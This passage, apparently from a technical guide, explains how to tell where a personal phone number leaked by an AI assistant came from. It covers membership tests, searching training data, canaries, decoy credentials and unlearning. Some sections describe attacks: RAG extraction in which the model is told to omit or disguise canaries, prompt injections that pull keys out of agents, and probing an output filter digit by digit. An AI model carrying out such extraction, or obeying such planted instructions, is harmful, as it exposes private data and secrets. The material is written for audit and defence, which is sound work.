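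For documents the model saw once, the insertion raised the log-probability by an average of 0.0221 per token, or about 2% in probability. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so the effect is real. But the AUC was 0.767, and at a 1% false positive rate the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents. If 0.2% of the tested documents are members, more than 99% of the flags at that setting are wrong.

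Several details matter for private data:

- **Repetition helps a lot.** For research papers that the model saw one, two, four and eight times, the test caught 6%, 14%, 41% and 79% at a 1% false positive rate. These figures are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs for each repeated exposure. A phone number that many directories have copied should be easier to detect than one on a single page.
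- **Short posts can be detectable.** With a separate threshold for each type of document, the test caught 52% of posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, but 5.5% of research papers. The tester needs the near-perfect reference and known non-members of the same type.
- **The signal fades.** Documents inserted early in the stage had kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Turning the model into a chat assistant removed little, and 89% of the remaining average effect survived.
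- **Collections are much easier than single records.** With the twin as reference, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the developer had trained on the set. With an older published version of the model as reference, it took 87 pairs.

A hospital that suspects a developer of training a model on thousands of its letters has a much better chance of showing it than a patient with one letter.

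### The case against membership tests as proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that the problem goes deeper than weak tests. Three of the four researchers were at ETH Zurich. A convincing test needs a known false positive rate, which for Dana's page is

false positive rate = P(the test flags the page | the model trained without the page)

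The condition on the right is the null hypothesis, the claim the test tries to reject. Under this hypothesis, the model was trained the same way on the same data, but without Dana's page. To measure how often the test would flag the page in that case, someone would have to train the model many times without it. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and even the developer would be reluctant to pay for so many training runs.

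Testers therefore run the test on the one existing model and measure how often it flags control pages known not to be in the training data. Zhang and colleagues show with a toy example that this rate can be far from the true false positive rate. Suppose that, because of chance in training, half of the models trained without Dana's page would predict it well, while none would predict the control pages well. A test that flags well-predicted pages would flag none of the controls, giving a measured false positive rate of 0%, but the true rate for Dana's page would be 50%.

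A ranking test avoids this problem, but only if the suspected text was drawn at random from the same set as the controls. Zhang and colleagues explain why controls gathered afterwards rarely meet that condition. Articles from after the cutoff mention new events and people. Taking suspected texts from just before the cutoff and controls from just after it makes their style similar, but the developer may have downloaded that website a year earlier. In that case, none of the suspected texts would be in the training data and the test would find nothing. Published cutoff dates can also be inaccurate. This approach can't help with a page published long before the cutoff, such as one from 2016.

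Publishing a text changes other texts that the model trains on, so even unpublished drafts, which the author could have published instead, can be misleading controls. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A developer removes every excerpt of the books from its training data but keeps Wikipedia. The model will still assign the real text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because the rest of the web mentions Harry Potter so often.

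Banaei and colleagues found that research papers they never inserted gained 0.0421 per token, because the model had trained on other papers. Inserting a paper had an effect of only 0.0232. A tester who compared two models without matched controls could conclude that the developer had used a paper when it had only used similar ones.

The same weakness could make a case fail in court. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, studied image models and imagined an auditor who shows a judge a list of records that a company supposedly trained on. The company responds with similar records that everyone agrees it never used, and the test flags many of them too. In their experiments, the false positive rate on such lookalikes was up to several thousand times the overall rate. They conclude that the tests are better at identifying a group of similar records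 than the exact record. In a related problem, firearms examiners' false positive rate rose from 0.02% to 1.5% when researchers stopped guaranteeing that the right gun was among the samples.

### What the matched-control test changes

The test that Cooper and colleagues proposed in July 2026 relies on the controls that Zhang and colleagues distrust. Its guarantee depends on how well the controls match the suspects, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that matching is a best effort in practice. The guarantee is also an average over many draws of suspects and controls, so it doesn't give the false positive rate for one page with one fixed set of controls.

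The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zhang and colleagues accept that extracting a text from a model can prove the model was trained on it, provided the text is long or random and the prompt doesn't give it away. They estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. If Dana tries 500 prompts and a billion numbers are plausible, the estimate is one in two million. Real models are more likely to produce some digits than others, so the true rate is higher, and the matched controls of Cooper and colleagues can be used to estimate how much higher.

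The strength of the evidence depends on how large the signal is compared with any plausible mismatch between the record and its controls. A single exposure makes each token about 2% more likely, while Banaei and colleagues measured a drift of about 4% on papers the model never saw, so imperfect controls can easily produce a false result of that size. In the earlier example, Dana's number scored 0.9 and the best control scored one in 100,000, so a mismatch would have to explain a factor of 90,000. The ETH argument therefore still defeats ordinary membership tests, which rely on a slightly low loss, but it is much weaker against a strongly memorized random string.

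Phone numbers have a further advantage, which neither paper discusses. The last six digits of Dana's number are arbitrary, so an investigator can keep the page and the prompt fixed and score all one million possible endings. The chance that Dana's real ending would rank first by luck is about one in a million. Canaries are designed to allow this kind of test. The Harry Potter objection is also weaker here. If another directory copied the number and the model learned it there, the developer still trained on Dana's number, though not on the page Dana had in mind.

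### Searching the training data itself

This inference is unnecessary if someone can search the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the OLMo models' entire training set of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

It relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the places where "07700 900123" occurs are therefore next to each other. A search can look at the middle entry, discard the half that can't contain the number, and repeat, which takes only about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries. Tracing answers that averaged 458 tokens took 4.46 seconds each on one machine without graphics cards.

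OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch can't start or end in the middle of a word, or run past a full stop or a line break. The system keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer, choosing those made up of the rarest tokens, and shows up to ten documents for each.

For a leak, it is better to query the index directly than to rely on that display, because the filter could drop the stretch that contains the number. As with the trace, the investigator has to search for every usual format of the number. Small changes also make longer texts harder to match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace found the source of short code fragments well but fell far behind a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens, after the researchers renamed the variables.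 Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share.

If a search shows that Dana's number appears nowhere in the complete training data, in any format, the model can't have memorized it. The investigator can then check whether the number came from the context or was a guess. A membership test can never rule out memorization this way, because a weak signal looks much the same as no signal.

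Outsiders can't run these searches on a closed model because they don't have its training data, but the developer can. Liu, Blanton and colleagues note that the method works for any model whose provider holds the full training set. Their index needed 40 terabytes of disk, a small expense for a company that trains large models. An outsider can at most search public archives such as Common Crawl. A hit there shows that the number was available to developers, but not whether a particular developer kept that page after filtering. Making such an index public also makes it easier for strangers to find private data.

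Another approach, influence functions, estimates how much an answer would change if a given document had not been in the training data. It uses gradients, which describe how training on a document would change the weights. This comes closer to what an investigator wants to know than a text match does, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues call the calculation intractable for trillions of tokens. It may be feasible for a developer with a short list of suspect pages, although the result would still be an estimate, and the developer would need another way to identify those pages first.

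### Testing a document store

A person without access to the trace can also test whether a document is in the store that an assistant searches. This is easier in one way than testing for training data, because the assistant puts the retrieved text directly into the model's context, where even a single copy has a strong effect.

In *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?*, Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen (2024) quoted a document in a prompt and asked the model whether the document appeared in the context, yes or no. They used medical questions from patients and emails from the energy company Enron. For each collection, they put 8,000 documents in the store and left out 2,000. The table shows how often each model output yes.

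| Model | Medical: in the store | Medical: not in the store | Emails: in the store | Emails: not in the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 100% | 61% | 100% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 20% | 78% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 42% | 10% | 61% | 17% |

If there is an even chance that a medical document is in the store, a yes from Llama is right about 83% of the time and a yes from Flan about 62%. One likely reason for the false yeses is that the question itself contains the document, so the model receives the text whether or not the document is in the store and has to work out which copy the question is about.

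A "no" can also be worthless as evidence that a document is absent from the store. When the researchers instructed Llama not to answer questions about its context, it answered "yes" for only 9% of the medical documents that were in the store. Most of its other replies were "unanswerable".

Liu, Zhang and Long (2024), in *Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, hide part of the document instead. The test has four steps:

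1. Split the document into equal parts, usually between 5 and 20.
2. In each part, blank out the word that a small language model finds hardest to predict. Skip common words, and never blank two words in a row.
3. Give the text with its blanks to the assistant and ask it to fill them in. The text is still close enough to the original for the search to find the document, if the store has it.
4. Count the correct words, and conclude that the document is in the store if more than about half are right.

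On the medical data, the assistant filled about 90% of the blanks correctly when the store held the document and about 20% when it didn't. Across three data sets, the AUC was 0.86 to 0.90. Asking the assistant directly gave an AUC of 0.49 to 0.52 on the same data, no better than guessing. Anderson and colleagues got 0.74 to 0.89 with the direct question on different models, so the success of that method seems to depend heavily on the model.

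The operator of a customer service assistant could block a text full of blanks because it is an unusual message. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and Suri, 2025) describes a test that instead uses about 30 ordinary questions, which the assistant can answer only if it has the document. At a 1% false positive rate, this test caught about twice as many stored documents as earlier tests, and it cost less than two cents per document. Simple detectors flagged the prompts of earlier tests up to 76 times as often as these questions.

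All these tests can give a false yes when the model already knows the document from training. Suppose Dana wants to know whether a staff profile is in the company's store, and an almost identical profile is on the old conference page. With ten blanks and a 20% chance of guessing each one, a model that has never seen the profile gets six or more right about 0.6% of the time. If the model learned enough from the conference page in training to have a 60% chance on each blank, it gets six or more right about 63% of the time, even when the profile isn't in the store. Choosing words that are hard to guess only partly prevents this. GPT-2 XL, the small model that picked the words, dates from 2019, and a word it can't predict may be easy for a current model that trained on the page.

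As a control, Dana can give the same blanks to the same model through the developer's API, without the company's store, and discard every blank the model fills correctly. Blanking out details that appear only in the internal version, such as a room number or a line manager's name, works even better. The test will also come back positive if a second document in the store repeats the same facts, and a control run without the store can't detect that.

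False negatives have a simpler cause. In the test with blanks, the search missed about 13% of the stored medical documents. Many products also search only the files that the current user is allowed to open, so a negative result in Dana's account doesn't show what a colleague's assistant can find.

### In the data, but not the cause

Even a perfect membership test would not show where a leaked record came from, because a record can be in the training data without being what produced the answer. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 records that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training set, and 713 of them were. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each record and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50. Even the member record most likely to be reproduced would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of appearing.

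OLMoTrace has the same limit. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against reading a matching document as the cause of the answer. A number that appears on ten pages in the training data gives ten matches, which don't show which page the model learned it from. If the contact list was also in the context that day, the model may have used none of those pages. Even if Dana proved that the conference page was in the training data, the developer could still be right that the leak came from the operator's contact list.

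For a document store, a positive test means that the assistant can find the file today. The operator may have added the file after the leak, or the search may have returned something else at the time. The trace of the original answer shows which documents the model received, and rerunning the model without the file shows whether the file affected the answer.

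## What can planted canaries prove?

Membership tests on ordinary records are weak proof because nobody can measure how the model would have scored a record without training on it. An operator can avoid this problem by planting a canary in the data set beforehand. A canary is a unique random marker whose later appearance shows where the data went. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2019) develops the method for models that predict text and describes its use on Smart Compose, the Google tool that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email.

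### Why a random marker works

Suppose Dana's company is about to fine-tune a model on its staff records. The operator can run the test in four steps.

1. Have a computer draw a nine-digit number, with every number equally likely. X is the set of all one billion possible numbers.
2. Add an invented employee to the records, with the number as a staff reference, and write down the number and the date.
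3. After training, give the model the record up to "staff reference:" and score how probable it finds each number in X.
4. Sort the numbers by score and find the canary's rank.

A model that never trained on the canary may still prefer some numbers to others, but this does no harm. Only k numbers can fill the top k places, and the random draw was no more likely to pick those than any others. Therefore

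false positive rate = P(the canary ranks in the top k | the model trained without it) ≤ k / |X|

With nine digits and k = 1,000, the bound is 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million. Zhang and colleagues prove this bound and point out that it needs no retrained models. The other numbers act as exactly matched controls, because any of them could have been the canary.

Carlini and colleagues express the rank as exposure, measured in bits:

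exposure = log2 |X| − log2 (rank of the canary)

Each extra bit halves the chance that the rank is a coincidence.

| Rank among a billion numbers | Chance of ranking this high without training | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a billion | 29.9 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 19.9 bits |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits |
| 500 million | 1 in 2 | 1.0 bit |

Scoring a billion numbers takes a lot of computation, so an operator can score a random sample instead. If the canary beats every number in a random sample of a million, its rank in the full list is very probably 3,000 or better, which gives an exposure of at least 18 bits.

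Carlini and colleagues added the canary "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on it. The canary ranked as the most likely version of the sentence, about fifteen times more likely than the runner-up, which differed by one digit. A high rank doesn't mean that the model will produce the canary unprompted. When they planted a sentence containing a US Social Security number, the model completed the number after they supplied its first two to four digits.

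An investigator who can see only the model's answers can still use a canary by prompting the model until it produces the exact nine digits. The chance of a coincidental match within 500 attempts is at most one in two million for a canary, whereas that figure was only an estimate for Dana's phone number.

The limit holds only if the draw is truly random and has no effect on the rest of the training data. Nine digits that an employee makes up and types by hand are not truly random. To keep the canary from affecting other data, it should contain nothing that anyone would want to repeat. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding it in the code of a web page, where only crawlers are likely to find it. In a dispute, the developer could object that the accuser chose the number after seeing which one the model ranked highest. The accuser could rule this out by depositing the number with a neutral party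 before training.

### One canary for each source

Planting a different canary in each source can show which one leaked. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), researchers built websites that gave each visiting scraper its own version of the text, with ten details generated for that visitor. When a chatbot's answer contained one of these details, the researchers could tell which scraper had collected it.

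Dana's company could do the same inside its assistant. The operator gives each place its own random number and attaches it to something that fits there, such as an invented colleague in a document store or an invented email in a mailbox. The product's code then searches every answer for all the numbers, in every usual format. If one appears, the operator asks the question again after removing all instructions, memories, documents and tool results from the context.

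| Where the canary is | What its appearance in an answer means | What it means if the canary also appears with an empty context |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | The model probably recalled it from its weights | The weights hold it |
| System instructions | The model disclosed its instructions | Someone trained the model on logged contexts |
| Human resources document store | The search returned human resources text to this user | Text from that store entered the training data |
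| Sales document store | The search returned sales text to this user | Text from that store entered the training data |
| Mailbox tool | A mailbox search supplied text for the answer | Mailbox text entered the training data |
| A test user's account | The product mixed two users' data | The test user's chats entered the training data |

The operator can test for leaks in advance by having someone log in as an ordinary employee and ask about the invented colleague in the human resources store. If the assistant gives the staff reference, the operator has found a faulty permission without exposing a real person.

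Private text can move from a model's context into a later model's weights. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes a way to test for this by planting a habit instead of a secret. The auditor puts a random marker in a document and adds an instruction to the question, telling the model to insert a certain emoji sequence or string of punctuation after the first clause of its answer if the document contains the marker. If a provider trains on such exchanges, the model may learn the habit. An auditor could then ask about a marked document without the instruction and check whether the sequence still appears.

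### Canaries in training data

Like the matched-control test, the rank test limits false alarms but not misses. The number of misses depends heavily on the choice of canary.

Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, argue that developers who plant random text underestimate how much their models memorize. They fine-tuned models from four families and planted 1,000 canaries, each a single token at the end of an ordinary passage. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, a simple loss test caught 4.2% of the canaries that used the usual random tokens, at a 1% false positive rate. The same test caught 49.6% of the canaries that used tokens found nowhere else in the training data. The model had never adjusted its parameters for those tokens before, so even a little training had a clearly detectable effect.

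Such a canary is a good way to find out whether a developer used a data set, but it doesn't reliably show whether the model memorized Dana's number, which consists of ordinary digits and is harder to learn. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) therefore favours canaries closer to normal text, made by having a model write with more randomness than usual. It also suggests repeating a canary to represent a secret shared by a small group, such as a door code that appears in several people's emails.

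How the secret appears in the training example matters just as much. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) fine-tuned models to turn rough emails into formal ones. The formal version of each planted email contained a four-digit code. When the rough version also contained the code, the models learned to copy it and could not recall it later, even after many repetitions. When the code was only in the formal version, the models had to produce it from the surrounding details, and later recall could become reliable.

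If Dana's company fine-tunes a model on the same kind of task, a phone number that appears in both versions of an email is at much lower risk than one that appears only in the finished version. The canaries have to follow the same pattern as the real records, or the operator will measure the wrong risk. To distinguish recall from copying, Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing each canary with its code visible, removed, and replaced by a different one.

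They also found that canaries affect one another. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on a mixture of canaries that appeared between 2 and 64 times each, those that appeared twice had an exposure well above the baseline. When every canary appeared twice, exposure fell to the baseline. Canaries that came late in training could also leave a stronger signal than earlier ones repeated many more times. These effects don't weaken the limit on false alarms, but an operator who finds no trace of a canary can't conclude that the model has forgotten the real records.

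### Canaries in the context

Canaries in retrieved documents are easier to detect because the model receives the exact text. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CanaryRAG, a system meant to catch users who try to copy a whole document store through an assistant. Its code adds random strings to each retrieved passage just before the model runs. Ordinary answers shouldn't include these strings, so if one appears, the code stops the answer before the user sees that part.

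An attacker who knows about the strings can tell the model to leave them out or encode its output. CanaryRAG runs the model a second time in parallel, adding an instruction to reveal the strings to the user's question. If the strings don't appear in that run, something in the user's question is probably suppressing them, and the system raises an alarm. The table shows the share of attacks that Xie and colleagues detected on a medical assistant.

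| Attack | Answer checked alone | With the second run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request to reveal documents | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Attacker tells the model to omit the strings | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Attacker has the model disguise its output | 23.4% | 95.6% |

Across three assistants, false alarms occurred on 0.08% to 0.15% of harmless questions. At those rates, an assistant that answers 100,000 questions a day would raise 80 to 150 false alarms a day, so an alarm justifies opening the trace but doesn't establish a leak. A random string in the answer is close to proof that the model copied from the retrieved text, but a string missing from the second run is weaker evidence, because the model may have failed to follow the instruction.

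CanaryRAG would probably miss the leak of Dana's number, because the model can answer an employee's request for one phone number without copying the canary string next to it. Xie and colleagues designed CanaryRAG to stop large-scale copying and do not claim that it protects single facts.

Companies also put private examples directly into a model's instructions, such as past cases that show how to handle a new one. In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) test whether an outsider can detect such an example. They flip a coin to decide whether one of 20 examples will contain a random string of 64 characters. Then they ask the model a question designed to get a different answer if the string is present, and guess from the answer whether it is. Guessing blindly is right 50% of the time.

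They tried this on Llama 3.3 70B with a defence that blends several answers and adds random noise. When the task was summarising conversations, their guesses were right 95.8% of the time with the noise turned off and 57% to 59% of the time at the strictest setting they tabulated. They also tried using GPT-5 to check each answer for leaks. This filter blocked a plain request to print all the examples but not the canary test, in which the model's answer could be a single harmless-looking label.

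The test worked badly on small models. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy stayed between 50% and 53%, and Choi and colleagues think the model was too poor at following the test's instructions. Failing to detect a canary in a weak model is therefore little reassurance. Detecting one shows that the example affects the model's answers, but not that the model would reveal it to someone who didn't already know it, because the most effective questions contained the canary itself.

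### Decoy credentials for agents

Agents often hold passwords and access keys, which attackers try to extract by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, plant decoy credentials in the agent's context and use a detector to search the agent's text for them. The decoys imitate the format of real keys, so an attacker can't filter them out by appearance.

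A leaked key triggers the alarm only if it is a decoy. For an attacker who takes one key and can't tell the difference,

chance of detection = decoys / (real keys + decoys) × chance that the detector recognises a decoy

The detector recognised a single leaked decoy 99% of the time. With two real keys and eight decoys in the context, the chance of catching the theft is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%. That chance can fall to zero if a label shows which key the agent's tools use.

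The results on full attacks were much lower. The decoy detector alone caught 30% of a mixture of published attacks. It raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. On 50 invented conversations in which an attacker extracted credentials a little at a time, it caught 6%, since no single message contained a whole key. The detector also reads only the agent's text, so it misses a key that the agent passes to a tool, for example in a web request. Chauhan and Revankar recommend searching tool calls in the same way before they run.

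A decoy that turns up is still excellent evidence of a leak because it has no legitimate use, but not finding one means little when the detector misses 70% of attacks.

### What a canary misses

A canary has to be in place before the leak. Dana's number has already appeared on an employee's screen, so a canary planted now can't show how it got there. The operator can plant one in each suspected store and watch for the next leak. Canaries in documents and tools work from the next question onwards, but one in the training data can't work until the next training run.

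A canary can also show that text came from a particular data set without showing where a real record came from. Suppose an answer contains both Dana's number and the canary from the human resources store. The model evidently received text from that store, but it could have taken the number from an email signature in the same context. If the answer contains the number without the canary, the store could still be the source, because the model may have copied only that line. The operator needs the trace and a rerun without the document to connect the store to Dana's number.

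Canaries on web pages may never reach a model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested pages with planted comments against filters like those that prepare training data for the OLMo models. The rule-based filters passed 28.8% of the pages, the language filters 40.4% and the quality filters 47.1%. If each figure is a share of the pages that reached that stage, 5% to 6% got through all of them. Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference in this test. But it could remove copies of a canary that an operator repeats on many identical pages to make it easier to memorize, so each copy should sit in different text.

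A canary is also much more likely to survive filtering inside a normal-looking page or program than surrounded by nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. One of them, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in a maze of worthless pages. The paper's reconstruction of the filters behind FineWeb, a public training set, kept 3.0% of the maze pages. A similar reconstruction for StarCoder2, a model that writes code, kept 93.6% of the deliberately faulty code from another tool.

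A marker's position on the page also affects whether it reaches the model. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) planted markers in web pages and ran the pages through the clean-up steps that agents apply before reading. Simple programs kept almost all the visible markers reported in the paper. When a language model extracted the text, each of these markers survived more than 60% of the time. In a separate test with a hacking agent, markers in hidden fields and metadata reached the model less often than those in filenames and visible text.

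These results concern pages that an agent reads, not training data, but they suggest a problem with hiding a canary in a page's code. Hiding it keeps people from repeating it, which protects the statistics, but makes data cleaning more likely to remove it. A reference number in small print at the foot of the page is a reasonable compromise, since a crawler will collect it and few readers will care about it.

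Rewriting destroys any exact marker, but a canary can also be a planted meaning. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes adding invented claims, such as a fictitious gold standard for network security, to about 1% of a collection's documents. A test for the claims still had an AUC of 0.864 after every document was paraphrased. Chocron and colleagues similarly gave each web page a random combination of five features of style and subject. Their detector recognised 96.9% of the marked pages, and 96.2% after rewriting, but it also flagged 10.6% of unmarked pages. This false positive rate of about one in ten is far higher than the one in a million possible with an exact marker, so meaning-based canaries suit large collections better than accusations about a single leak.

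A canary can identify a single source only while it exists in one place. If it reaches the open web, for example through a shared chat, any developer's model may learn it. Choi and colleagues warn that a canary in the pre-training data can produce many false alarms in their test, because the model recognises the string whether or not it is in the context.

Testing can also spread a canary, because typing it into a consumer chatbot puts it in the provider's logs, which may become training data. The operator should keep the list of canaries secret and test through accounts whose data the provider doesn't train on. Once a canary has appeared in public, the operator should record the date and plant a new one, because the old canary can be clean evidence of the original source only in models trained before that date.

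## What repair does each source call for?

Stopping a leak and removing the data are separate jobs, and the operator has to check each one. The table gives a starting point for repairing each of the seven candidate sources.

| Source | What stops the leak | What removes the data | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or conversation | Delete the conversation | Delete copies in logs; change any exposed password | Search the logs for the string |
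| Stored memory | Turn memory off | Delete the memory and the chats behind it | Ask again in the same account |
| Retrieved document | Correct the permissions | Delete the document, its search index entries, caches and backups | Ask again from the account that saw the leak |
| Tool result | Narrow the tool's access | Often nothing, because the data belongs where it is | Make the same tool call without the model |
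| Weights | Filter the output | Retrain, or withdraw the model | Compare with matched controls |
| Mixed sessions | Fix the fault | Delete the misdirected copies | Recreate the fault with test accounts |
| Guess | Block or correct the output | Nothing to delete | Repeat the question with search off |

### Repairs outside the weights

Before deleting anything, the operator should store one copy of the trace and the suspected text under restricted access, because nobody can reproduce the original answer without them.

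If an employee pasted Dana's number into a chat, deleting the chat keeps the number out of later contexts. The operator should delete any stored memory together with the chats it came from, because some products could recreate the memory from the old text. If the operator trains on its logs, it should also remove the chat from the next training set, which is far easier than removing the number from the weights. An exposed password needs changing first, since this makes every copy useless, including copies the operator can't reach.

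The operator should probably correct the permissions on the emergency contact list, because Ana and Ben still need it. If nobody needs the list, the operator can delete it, but deleting the file may not be enough. Search systems usually split a document into passages and store an embedding of each one, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The search can keep returning a passage until the operator also removes its text and embedding from the index. Cached copies can remain available after access to the original ends, as when Copilot kept returning code from repositories that were no longer public. Restoring a backup can also bring the document back, so the operator should keep a list of deleted items and delete them again after every restore.

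To check the repair, the operator can search the index for the number in every common format, then ask the original question from the employee's account, because an administrator's account has different permissions and could give a misleading result.

A tool should have only the access its task requires, such as the employee's own mailbox rather than the whole company's. The operator should test the new limit by calling the tool directly and checking that the mail system rejects a request outside it. Testing through the model isn't enough, because a model that declines to make the request once may make it the next time.

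When a fault mixes users' data, the operator has to fix the code, then search the logs for every reply that went to the wrong person while the fault existed. It should not delete Dana's records, because they belong in Dana's account. It can test the fix with two accounts that hold different canaries, under the conditions that caused the fault, such as a burst of cancelled requests.

A guessed phone number has no record to delete. Retraining might only lead the model to guess another number, which may also belong to someone. The product's code can compare each phone number in a draft answer with the context and withhold any that doesn't appear there. This would also stop the model from leaking numbers it memorized in training, but it would block correct public numbers, such as a bank's helpline, unless the assistant looked them up first.

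### Filtering the output

If the weights hold Dana's number, an output filter is the quickest repair. It can check outputs against keyed fingerprints of private numbers, so the operator needn't store the numbers in readable form. But Dana's number stays in the weights, and other products built on the same model remain unprotected. A filter that looks for digits also misses a number written in words or in code.

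Filtering by name blocks too much because it affects everyone who shares the name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error instead of writing certain names, including "David Mayer", and the block drew attention to those names. OpenAI said a tool had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake.

A filter can also confirm the text that it hides. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Gemini 2.5 Pro blocks a passage copied from a book, it can return an empty response along with the book's title and the passage's position. A similar filter for phone numbers would be risky, because someone who had all but the last three digits of Dana's number could ask the assistant to repeat the number with each of the 1,000 possible endings and see which one it blocked. Limiting repeated attempts would help.

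### How unlearning works

Unlearning is a short extra round of training that aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain records. The developer collects these records into a forget set and usually adds a retain set of ordinary text that the model should still handle well. In the general form that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, training minimises

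total = forgetting penalty + α × retention penalty

The forgetting penalty is high while the model still predicts the forget set well. The retention penalty rises as the model gets worse at the retain set. α sets the balance between the two penalties.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, changes the weights to raise the loss on Dana's record, whereas ordinary training lowers it. Negative preference optimization treats the record as an answer to avoid and lowers its probability. Refusal training teaches the model to reply "I don't know".

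Some methods presented as unlearning only rewrite the prompt or adjust the output probabilities, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, as Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Such methods can stop a leak, but they don't remove the data when someone exercises a legal right to erasure.

The developer also has to find the records first. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, consider it practically impossible to find every private item in a web-scale training set, so a developer will usually have only some of the copies. They found that forgetting spreads to records outside the forget set, but in a way that is hard to predict. In a collection of Enron emails, the spread was almost uncorrelated with who wrote to whom (−0.04) and much more strongly correlated with whether two records would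 change the weights in similar ways (0.73).

### Bringing removed data back

Hu and colleagues invented 400 people, each with a birth year, a blood type, a postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They trained a model until it memorized these details, then tried to remove some of them with five unlearning methods. After one form of gradient ascent, the model typically answered questions about the removed postcodes with nonsense. The researchers then considered only letters and digits, and picked the least likely one at each position. This recovered up to 97% of the removed postcodes.

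The trick works because unlearning can push the right answer to the bottom of the ranking. A model that never trained on Dana's number gives each digit a probability of roughly one in ten. If an unlearned model gives the correct digits a probability of one in a million, anyone who can read the probabilities can pick them out. A check with matched controls should therefore confirm that Dana's number scores neither unusually high nor unusually low after the repair.

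Fine-tuning an unlearned model on related data, called relearning, can also restore records. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) fine-tuned models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first group. This recovered 88% of the original accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested 19 methods on private data and found that most changed mainly the model's final layers, leaving the data in earlier ones. Even after they improved the methods, fine-tuning recovered about 30% of the private items.

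Sometimes nobody has to attack the model at all. Operators often round a model's weights to save memory, a step called quantization. Zhang and colleagues found that models unlearned with a retention penalty kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Their explanation is that unlearning makes very small changes, so that the model stays useful, and rounding erases them. The size of each rounding step is

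step = largest weight / 2^(bits − 1)

Suppose the largest weight is 0.8 and unlearning changes another weight from 0.432 to 0.428. With 4-bit quantization, weights round to multiples of 0.1, so both values become 0.4 and the change disappears. With 8-bit quantization, weights round to multiples of 0.00625, and the two values stay different.

Zhang and colleagues used news articles and Harry Potter books. Hu and colleagues found that quantization restored little of the private data they tested, so the 83% figure may not apply to phone numbers. But the least-likely-token trick worked on the same kind of data, so a record may still be in the model even if quantization doesn't restore it.

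Newer methods have reduced the problem but not solved it. *TULIP* (2026) withstands 8-bit rounding but weakens at 4 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) still reports large recoveries of unlearned material at 4 bits for several older methods. For one of them, the score on a measure of retained material rose from 0 to 71.

The most promising defense against relearning is *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026). The paper reports that older methods mostly alter patterns the model also uses for ordinary text, and that an attacker's fine-tuning alters the same patterns and so undoes the removal. RepSelect avoids the most heavily shared patterns. In tests on three models and five data sets, one of them about real people, it lowered the probability of the removed answers after relearning by 4 to 40 times as much as the best older method.

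That is an advance, but even a reduction several times larger than before can still be small. In one example, a 13% reduction per token leaves about 0.1% of the original probability over a 50-token answer (0.87^50), but it would leave about 29% over the nine free digits of a phone number (0.87^9). Short secrets therefore need a much larger reduction per token than long passages do for the same overall effect.

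Checking a repair also requires a good measure. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the membership test Min-K% scored 0.436 before unlearning and 0.424 after. Both scores are worse than guessing, so the test couldn't show whether unlearning had changed anything. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compares 20 measures on 150 unlearned models, including after 4-bit rounding and after one pass of relearning. A developer checking a repair should likewise test the rounded version that customers will use.

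### Overwriting the record with Whiteout

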